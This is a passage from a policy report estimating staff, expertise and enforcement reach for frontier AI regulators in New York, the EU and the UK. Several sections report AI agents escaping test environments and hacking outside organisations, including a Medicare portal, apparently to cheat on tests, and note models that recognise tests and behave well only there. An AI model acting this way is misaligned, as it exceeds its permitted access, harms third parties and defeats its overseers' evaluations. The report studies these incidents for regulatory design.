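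By late November, the registration portal was open. The Attorney General had announced an AI enforcement unit but was still hiring lawyers for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Neither this unit nor DIGIT will work only on frontier AI. The unit also enforces laws on chatbots and data security, and National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) lists online safety and algorithmic pricing among Hochul's plans for DIGIT. Either team's headcount would therefore overstate the staff available for the RAISE Act.

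New York's definition of a critical safety incident will keep the number of reports down, because most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. But the state may hear nothing about near misses. Spangler mentions several recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. When a break-out injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

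The act also requires DIGIT to review developers' incident reports but sets no deadline. Requiring developers to report within 72 hours achieves little if DIGIT then takes two weeks to read the report.

### The tasks behind the rules

All five scenarios draw on the same seven tasks, in different proportions.

| Task | What officials do | Where it is heaviest |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Write definitions, forms and test standards, and revise them | Audit and approval, because auditors and applicants need a standard to follow |
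| Reading filings | Check documents for gaps and compare them with earlier ones | Disclosure |
| Requests for information | Ask for missing records and test data, and chase the answers | Evaluation and approval |
| Testing | Look for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat safeguards | Evaluation and approval |
| Inspection | Visit offices and data centres, and examine security and computing records | Training limit |
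| Incident response | Judge how serious a report is and alert other authorities | Disclosure and evaluation |
| Litigation | Bring penalty cases and defend decisions in court | Approval, because a refusal can cost a developer a great deal |

Rule-making takes about as long for five developers as for forty, so even a narrow regime needs a minimum number of staff. The work of reading and testing grows with the number of models. Incident response needs staff with time to spare, because incidents are unpredictable.

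Litigation can begin before a regulator has penalised anyone. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. New York's lawyers may therefore have to defend the RAISE Act as well as bring cases under it.

### The workload formula

For tasks that officials repeat for each developer, the number of full-time equivalents is

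$$\text{FTE} = \frac{D \times R \times H}{P}$$

where *D* is the number of developers, *R* the reviews per developer each year, *H* the hours per review, and *P* the productive hours per official each year. Someone paid for 40 hours a week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but leave, training and meetings might reduce the productive hours to 1,500.

Suppose a regulator reviews each of 15 developers four times a year, and each review takes 800 hours, or roughly four weeks of work for five people.

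$$\frac{15 \times 4 \times 800}{1{,}500} = 32$$

If each review takes 3,000 hours, the regulator needs 120 full-time equivalents. These inputs are invented, but they show that the depth of a review can matter as much as the number of companies. A law that requires officials to "assess" a model could mean either figure, and the legislators who voted for it may not know which.

The formula leaves out rule-making and most litigation, which need a separate allowance. It also assumes that each model needs only one review. If a third of models need a second review that takes half as long, the number of officials needed rises from 32 to about 37.

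Disclosure needs far fewer people if officials mostly read. Suppose 15 large developers each file four quarterly summaries that take 20 hours to read, one framework that takes 60 hours and two model reports that take 20 hours each. Suppose also that officials spend 100 hours on each of ten incidents a year. The total is 3,700 hours, or about two and a half full-time equivalents. By that estimate, New York's small start is less alarming than it looks. But officials can't tell from reading a framework whether the company follows it, and the RAISE Act penalises companies that don't. Checking each company's conduct against its framework would add 12 full-time equivalents if it took 300 hours a quarter per company.

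### Wider coverage and crowded quarters

Lowering the coverage threshold brings in more developers. With four reviews per developer and 1,500 productive hours, the staff needed are:

| Developers covered | 800 hours per review | 3,000 hours per review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 40 |
| 15 | 32 | 120 |
| 40 | 85 | 320 |

The estimate in the bottom row is probably too high, because smaller companies tend to release fewer models. If each of the 25 extra developers needed only one review a year, at 800 hours per review, the regulator would need about 45 people instead of 85. A realistic estimate should therefore be based on the number of expected releases rather than the number of companies.

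Annual averages also hide busy periods. Each official has 375 productive hours in a quarter, so 32 officials can complete 15 reviews of 800 hours. That is exactly enough if the year's 60 reviews arrive evenly. But developers may release models close together, especially when they are competing. If 30 of the reviews arrive in the first quarter and ten in each of the others, the regulator needs 64 officials in the first quarter to keep up and about 21 in each later quarter.

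If the regulator keeps 32 people all year, it ends the first quarter with 15 unfinished reviews. The backlog falls to ten after the second quarter and five after the third, and clears at the end of the year, just before the next rush. If models needed approval before release, 15 would wait an extra quarter even though the regulator had enough staff on average. In the evaluation scenario, people would use those models for months before the government finished testing them.

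Regulators sometimes set deadlines that crowd their own workload. New York's guidance makes the quarterly risk summaries due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT could receive all of them in the same few weeks unless it agrees to other dates, which the law allows.

### Verifying a limit on training

To enforce a training limit, officials need to know what computers are being used for, including computers whose owners never announce a model, so the number of model releases no longer measures their workload.

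In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed using the chips themselves to check how models are trained. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information to prove which training run had produced them, and inspectors could later check that information against the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

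*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them, and hiring more inspectors would not solve that problem.

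Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a banned training run, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the banned run used 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those it used. If the total stock of chips grows tenfold and the run stays the same size, it uses only 0.1 percent of them, and inspectors need to sample 2,995 for the same chance. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that each chip's records are reliable. Finding undeclared data centres may be the hardest part of the job.

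The same workload formula applies to site visits, with data centres in place of developers. Suppose inspectors visit 100 data centres four times a year. If each visit takes six people a full week, including travel and preparation, it uses 240 hours of staff time, and the full programme needs 64 full-time equivalents. The inspectorate would also need people to analyse training records, maintain the equipment and look for hidden sites.

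The equipment could take longer to arrange than the staff. Suppose it takes two years to design a monitored chip and bring it into production, and data centres replace their chips every four years. If governments agreed at the start of 2027, monitored chips would replace the last older ones in 2033, three years after the scenario's deadline. A regime that had to work by 2030 would depend on attached devices and people for most of its checks.

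Inspection is easier while companies train their largest models in a few big data centres. Toner and Fist warned that strict rules on such centres could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips. Inspectors would then have more sites to visit, and each would be harder to find.

### Ways to cut the workload

A regulator that can't staff 60 reviews of 3,000 hours each could raise its threshold, review a random sample, or screen every model and fully review only those that cause concern. In the last row of the table, screening takes 40 hours per model and one model in five goes on to a full review.

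| Choice | Work each year | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 60 full reviews | 120 |
| Cover only five developers | 20 full reviews | 40 |
| Sample one model in four | 15 full reviews | 30 |
| Review by exception | 60 screenings and 12 full reviews | About 26 |

A high threshold makes it clear who is covered, but it exempts smaller developers, whose models may become dangerous as methods improve. It also rewards companies for staying just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where people split up payments to avoid the reporting rule for transactions above $10,000. New York's law makes this kind of avoidance harder by counting the computing power a developer uses to modify an existing model as well as the power used to train the original.

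Its revenue threshold leaves a different gap. A company with billions of dollars in investment but no sales could train the world's most capable model without counting as a large developer. It would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

Toner and Fist discuss an alternative in which regulation covers many companies and lets them apply for exemptions. Developers would have to show why they should be exempt, and officials would have to read the applications. Reading a hundred applications at 30 hours each would take two full-time equivalents.

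With about the same staff, a regulator can give every model an 800-hour review or give a sampled quarter of them a full 3,000-hour review. Sampling keeps every developer at some risk of a full review, but it works better against repeated violations than single ones. If a developer breaks a rule in all four of its releases, the chance of at least one full review is 68 percent. If it breaks the rule in only one, the chance is 25 percent, and the maximum fine would have to be four times as large to deter it as well as a certain review would. Sampling is therefore reasonable for late paperwork but poorly suited to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because no fine would undo the harm.

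Review by exception uses the fewest people in this example because it sends them where trouble seems likely. But it depends on screening, and much of the information used to screen comes from the developer. A company that fails to notice a dangerous capability will report nothing unusual, and one that learns what triggers a review can avoid it, so regulators also need warnings from other sources. The RAISE Act lets the public report incidents, but DIGIT must review only the reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. An overloaded office could legally leave the public's reports unread, although they may be its only warning when a company has missed or hidden a problem.

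## Estimating staff and technical expertise

A workload estimate gives the number of full-time equivalents that a regime needs. An agency's list of authorised posts overstates how many it has, because some posts are empty, some staff do other work, and new recruits take time to learn the job. The effective staff *E* is

$$E = A - V - O - (1 - q)N$$

where *A* is the number of authorised posts, *V* the vacancies, *O* the staff on other duties, *N* the recruits who are still learning, and *q* the share of a full workload that each recruit manages. An office with 100 posts might have 15 vacancies, 35 people on other duties, and ten recruits who work at half speed. It then has 45 effective staff, although a minister could describe it as an office of 100. Even 45 is slightly generous, because experienced staff lose time training the recruits.

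### Counting the EU AI Office

Published staff counts for the EU AI Office range from 35 to 165, mostly because they include different groups. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to Silicon Republic's *EU creates dedicated AI Office to help implement new rules* (2024). Sixty of them already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*.

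By mid-2026 the office had reached its target. It had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, according to a parliamentary reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In early August 2026, a Commission official gave the latest figure for the whole office, about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The European Commission's web page, *European AI Office*, still lists "more than 125", although it mentions events from May 2026.

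Press counts of the safety unit's staff are slightly lower than Virkkunen's. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. A few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have counted staff whom the journalists did not.

Another figure is probably a mistake. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. But the European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions no new team. McNeil may have mistaken the existing safety unit, which has close to 38 people, for an addition.

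The other doubtful figure is a total of about 165, from Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*. This seems to be the old figure of 125 plus 40 posts that the Commission plans to fill in 2027. The site lists Nair as a "Forkast mind", which suggests a machine wrote the article.

Most of the 145 do not supervise frontier models. Four of the office's six units promote AI research, innovation and use. The other two, for regulation and compliance and for AI safety, together had 71 people at the end of July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These figures already exclude vacancies, so only other duties and learning time remain to be subtracted.

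| Group | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | 145 | Commission official, August 2026 |
| The two enforcement units | 71 | Press report, July 2026 |
| AI Safety unit | 37 | Press report, July 2026 |
| Those who review models | 28 | Assumes one in four manages, administers or writes policy |
| Effective reviewers | 25 | Assumes six are recruits working at half speed |

The AI Office's 25 reviewers, at 1,500 productive hours each, have 37,500 hours a year. The regulator in the workload example had 60 reviews to do, four for each of 15 developers. Facing the same workload, the AI Office could complete 46 brief reviews at 800 hours each, or 12 thorough ones at 3,000 hours each.

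The last two rows of the table are guesses that affect the result. If half of the safety unit did something other than review models, the effective figure would be about 15. Starting from Virkkunen's figure of 40 would give 27. Lawyers in the compliance unit will also work on cases against frontier developers, so the office's total effort is larger than the reviewers' alone.

The enforcement staff are also taking on more duties. Under the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. It must therefore check whether chatbots identify themselves as machines, as well as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. According to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and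 run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. If the 40 posts for 2027 are part of that plan, much of the new staff's time will go on new duties.

### What forty recruits would add in 2027

The European Commission's call for applications, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates about 40 openings in 2027. These depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but the Commission has not published a breakdown by role.

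The Commission will gain fewer than 40 full-time equivalents in 2027 even if it fills every post. If recruits arrive evenly through the year, they will serve half a year each on average, or 20 person-years in total. If they also work at half speed for their first six months, the total falls to the equivalent of 12.5 person-years.

The office's record suggests that it may not fill every post on time. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By the following August it had about 145, a gain of roughly 20 over a much longer period than planned. Departures may explain some of the shortfall, but they also reduce capacity. At the same rate, the 40 posts would add about 23 people, who would supply only seven full-time equivalents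 in 2027.

Recruitment itself takes staff. In July 2026 the compliance unit advertised for an administrative assistant whose main tasks might include helping to recruit lawyers and technical staff for enforcement (European Commission, 2026).

### Where 160 supervisors would leave the office

The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare reports the number without the calculation behind it. The office had also hoped to reach 160 people by the end of 2025, but that target covered all six of its units.

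Other estimates are similar. Dagens PS puts the need at more than 150 people for the most powerful models, while the researcher Théophile Touzet thinks about 35 now do this work. Transformer reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. Eight think tanks repeated the call for 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). These figures may not be independent, because people who work on the same policy tend to read each other's reports.

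The workload formula provides a rough check on the figure of 160 staff. If three-quarters of them reviewed models, the office would have 120 reviewers, exactly the number needed to spend 3,000 hours on each of 60 models a year. The match is partly luck, since the inputs were invented, but it shows that 160 is a reasonable size for an office that examines every major model in depth. An office that spent 800 hours on each model would need far fewer staff.

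Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 28 people a year to a unit of 37, on top of replacing anyone who leaves. The whole office gained only about 20 in the year to August 2026. If Pour Demain's total includes lawyers and policy staff from the compliance unit, the starting point is 71 and the required growth is about 20 people a year. The office has grown that fast, but nearly all of its growth would have to go to these two units.

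Keeping 160 people would also be hard. The 2027 recruits will get one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. If all 160 staff had such contracts and stayed the full six years, the office would still have to replace about 27 people a year. It recruited the same number of technology specialists in its two hiring rounds of 2024.

### Pay and slow hiring

The AI Office's early difficulties came as much from how the Commission hires as from how much money it had. In 2024 it offered technology specialists a net monthly salary of about €4,180 with two years' experience and €4,670 with more than five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. A recruit in the more experienced group with two children under six would get about €6,170. The increase for two young children was therefore about three times the increase for at least three more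 years of experience. The pay scale is decent for civil servants with families, but it gives the office little to offer a senior researcher.

Transformer reports that the Commission advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million, more than eight times the top of that range. The Commission's rigid pay scales left managers little room to improve an offer. Recruits also had to be EU citizens, and informal pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further.

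Some applicants took other jobs while they waited. The first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, and the Commission was still working through it on 12 December, according to European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Senior posts took longer still:

| Post | Start of the wait | Filled | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
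| Head of AI safety | Office set up, June 2024 | December 2025 | 18 |
| Lead scientific adviser | Applications closed, December 2024 | By the end of July 2026 | About 19 |

The Commission had received dozens of applications by May 2025, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025), so a lack of applicants does not explain the second delay. The safety unit wrote much of the guidance for its new rules without a permanent head. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that another recent departure would lead to more leadership changes.

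Both posts are now filled. Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, while Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety within the unit, came from Google, according to tportal. The scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford computer scientist. A panel of 60 outside experts has also held its first meeting, but its members advise the office and are not on its staff.

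The rules that slowed hiring have changed much less. The 2026 call still requires EU citizenship and a Commission entrance test and offers a one-year initial contract. Dagens PS cites pay as a major reason recruitment is still slow. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues that the office needs more money and a different administrative approach, with competitive salaries and secure contracts.

### The British comparison

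The UK's AI Security Institute hired much faster. Transformer compared the two bodies in 2025, using the institute's own staff count from that August.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 125 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 | About 90 |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Pay | Fixed Commission scales | Above typical civil-service pay |
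| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |

AISI had about twice the staff, and the gap in technical staff was larger. Its 90 technical staff outnumbered the entire EU safety unit of 2026 by more than two to one. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes this to a structure that let it work like a start-up inside government. AISI also has no law to enforce, so it needs no posts for paralegals or case files. A country that wanted both AISI's tests and the AI Office's powers would need to pay for both kinds of staff.

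The funding figures do not cover a stated period, so they can't be used to compare spending per person. The British staff numbers are more than a year old. The table omits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for lack of current figures on its staff, budget, pay and hiring times.

The AI Office and AISI also compete for staff. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz went the other way. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that very few European nationals have the right skills, and that many who do prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

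### The skills an evaluation needs

A headcount doesn't show whether a team has the right mix of skills. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator needs a biologist to judge the model's answers and a red-teaming specialist to try to get past its safeguards as an adversary would. It also needs engineers to run the tests and someone who can design a fair comparison with what people could do without the model.

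The European Commission's 2026 call lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI safety, security, auditing, computing hardware, forecasting, and particular dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control. If half of the 40 posts went to technology specialists, each field would have two, unless some specialists covered more than one field.

Such a team is fragile. Suppose each specialist has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others.

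| Specialists in each of ten fields | Total | Chance that at least one field loses everyone in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89% |
| 2 | 20 | 34% |
| 3 | 30 | 8% |

Expanding the team from 10 to 30 people reduces the risk of a gap in expertise by a factor of eleven. Small offices can reach a similar result by training people in a second field, but that takes time away from reviews. If a replacement takes eight months to hire, a single departure can leave an office unable to test for a particular danger through several model releases.

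Skills also go out of date. In its 2024 call, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarised it, the office asked for a technical master's degree and at least a year's experience, and listed model evaluation and red-teaming as advantages. The 2026 call adds systems that act as agents, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, and the security of model weights. Someone the office hired in 2024 may have needed to learn all three on the job. If keeping up takes half a day a week beyond normal training, each official's productive time falls from 1,500 hours a year to about 1,300, and 25 reviewers do the work of 22.

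Legislators can't create expertise just by asking for it in a law. During negotiations on the 2026 amendments, members of the European Parliament proposed that the AI Office should have enough staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The proposal was without prejudice to the budget procedure, so it would not have funded any posts.

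### Dependence on developers

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that this leaves regulators open to "information capture", in which a company floods officials with complex material or shows them only the evidence that suits it. Officials who can't check a company's claims end up basing their decisions on its data. Von Knebel adds that understaffed regulators rely more heavily on companies, which worsens their lack of expertise.

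His examples include Boeing, which successfully lobbied to certify its own work. He argues that this let critical safety problems go undetected and contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration had far more experience with aircraft than any government has with frontier AI, so past expertise does not protect a regulator that stops doing its own checks.

Officials depend on developers for both access and explanation. Pisonero Hernández reports that before the AI Office gained its powers, the EU's cybersecurity agency was relying on Anthropic's offer to let it use the Mythos model. The law can compel access, but explanation is harder to compel. Even if a developer hands over every test result officials ask for, they may still be unable to tell which tests it should have run.

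Regulators need some help from developers, because only the developer knows how it trained its model. A reasonable measure of a regulator's dependence is the share of its conclusions that it could defend using evidence it had gathered or reproduced itself. A regulator that reran a fifth of a developer's tests and got the same results would have good reason to trust the rest, provided it chose which ones to rerun.

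### What more evaluators could not measure

Some limits on evaluation come from the state of the science, and extra staff would do little to remove them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are an example. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees discounts when they asked.

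Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An evaluator who saw only the improved results would have wrongly assumed that other offices were much like Anthropic's and concluded that the system was nearly ready for use. A larger team testing only in Anthropic's offices could have made the same mistake.

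Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. This is not true of agents, because their behaviour depends on the tools and people around them. They also think that occasional checks are not enough to oversee agents properly, and that good oversight takes deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments are struggling to provide.

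Testing in more settings would help, but it would require more staff. If the regulator in the workload example gave each model an 800-hour review in three settings instead of one, it would need 96 full-time equivalents instead of 32. Customers will use a popular agent in thousands of settings, though, and no one has a reliable way to choose the three that best predict the rest, so better methods for choosing would be more valuable than another 64 evaluators.

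Tests can also fail. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to McNeil. Both companies had full access to their models and employed specialists to test them. A score is hard to interpret when a model can tamper with the test, and a regulator that runs similar tests will face the same problem with less knowledge of the model.

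Rare failures show more clearly where additional resources stop helping. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the tests are automated, running that many mostly requires computing power. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, as Rost says recent models can, even a million trials may find nothing.

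### Signs of adequate expertise

Outsiders can judge an agency better by the quality of its work than by its employees' backgrounds. The Commission does not name most of its investigators, as tportal notes, and a list of their degrees would show little about whether the team works well together.

An agency's published evaluations are the most accessible sign of its technical expertise, if they describe the methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. An agency that reports only that a model "passed" could have copied the developer's results. Officials may have to withhold some details for security, such as how they got past a safeguard, but they can still publish the number of trials, their level of access and what they could not test.

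Finding flaws that the developer missed is stronger evidence. It also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed, using ecologists' method for counting animals. Suppose a developer reports 20 serious flaws in a model, and a regulator that has not seen the list finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The regulator has found half of the developer's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 are half of the total, so there are about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

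This calculation requires the two searches to be independent. If the regulator uses the developer's tools, both will tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by testing its staff on models in which another team has planted flaws. The share that the staff find is a direct measure of their expertise, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

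An agency's questions to developers are also evidence of its expertise. Von Knebel warns that regulators who fall behind become unable to ask critical questions. An agency needs no expertise to request "all safety documentation", but a request for the results of a named test on an earlier version of the model suggests that its staff have read the developer's previous answers carefully.

Retention matters most among the people who are hardest to replace. Losing three of 37 staff in a year is only 8 percent turnover, but it could remove everyone who knows how to test for cyberattacks. Wout Schellaert, who had carried out safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. One departure is weak evidence about retention across the office. A useful public figure would be the share of technical staff in each field who stay for at least two years.

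The AI Office's powers are still new, so it is too early to expect many published findings from it. AISI has been testing models since 2023, so it is fair to expect more from it.

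## Estimating enforcement reach

Finding a dangerous flaw in a model does little good unless someone makes the developer fix it. Enforcement takes five steps, and a failure at any one wastes the work on the others. A regulator has to learn of a possible breach, get access to the evidence, prove the breach, order a correction or impose a fine, and make that decision hold up in court and abroad.

If each step has some chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of getting through all five is the product:

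$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

With the invented values below, the regulator deals successfully with 7.2 percent of breaches.

| Step | Chance of success | Result for the whole chain if this step alone gains ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the breach | 40% | 9.0% |
| Getting access | 90% | 8.0% |
| Proving the breach | 50% | 8.6% |
| Ordering a correction or fine | 80% | 8.1% |
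| Making the decision hold | 50% | 8.6% |

The regulator hears of only 40 percent of breaches, so it could deal with no more than that even if the other four steps always succeeded. Raising a step's success rate by ten percentage points would help most at this weakest step and least at access, so a new legal right to inspect models would do very little for this regulator.

### Learning of a breach

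Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. In August 2026 the office also opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission. Companies that build products on another developer's model can report that developer through a third channel.

These sources did not fully inform the Commission about the summer incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. On 9 November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Neither a reporting duty nor a whistleblower can reveal an incident that the developer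 has not noticed.

Such incidents extend beyond one or two careless companies. In October, Virkkunen also listed cases involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs.

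An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September. A delay like that weakens every later step in enforcement. If the portal kept detailed access logs for only 60 days (an invented figure), the best evidence would have disappeared before anyone started looking. Extra AI specialists in Canberra would not have shortened the delay unless they were monitoring government websites for intruders. A law requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their agents have entered might have done more.

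### Requests for information and access to models

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models escalate in stages, as Lawfare explains. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of outside experts raises an alert about a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

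The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using either power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm also notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the office has to check a model's release date before it can demand anything.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, who represents model providers and saw the process from their side, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had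 neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

The Commission kept the recipients' names secret because these were "simple requests for information", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as binding, but under parallel rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. Nobody has had to settle the question, because every company that received the safety questions answered them, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

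The office then turned to the two companies behind the best-known incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their agents hacked other organisations |
| 2 August | The AI Office's powers begin |
| Late August | First requests for information |
| 14 October | Press reports say the Commission is investigating both companies |
| 6 November | Specific questions about the incidents |
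| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| Early December | Press reports say formal proceedings are planned |

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. The November questions asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) gives the date of the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October instead. Its unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

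Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had apparently not used its right to examine either company's models. It took three of those months to ask basic questions about the incidents. This is slow compared with AI development but normal for a European investigation, and a small team had to read replies from dozens of companies in the same period.

Regulators with access to a model also need somewhere to run it. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, officials may have to test models on the developer's computers, where the developer could see which tests they run.

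### Proving that an escape broke the law

The facts of the summer's incidents are easier to establish than most because the companies disclosed many of them. Showing that an escape broke the AI Act is harder, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers argue that it does not.

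The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico, one of its officials told reporters that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The text gives this view some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, a company could reply that it never meant to test in the real world, and a clause about deliberate trials does not clearly cover an accident during a closed test.

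Another argument avoids the exemption. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would have to show that the company should have foreseen the escape and took too little care to prevent it, but would not have to treat the escape itself as the breach.

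The choice of theory affects what the AI Office can do before the next incident. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, officials have no authority over the test environment until it has failed. If Article 55 covers development, they can ask about containment in advance, as they did in August. Article 55 is therefore the more useful basis for regulation, but it requires more expertise because officials must judge what a competent developer would have foreseen. The Commission can fine a company only if the breach was intentional or negligent, so a careful company with bad luck should not be fined.

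### Orders and fines

If the office proves a breach, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can settle the case by making them legally binding. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end a case without a finding against them. A settlement saves a small office a lot of litigation, provided it has enough staff to check that the company keeps its commitments.

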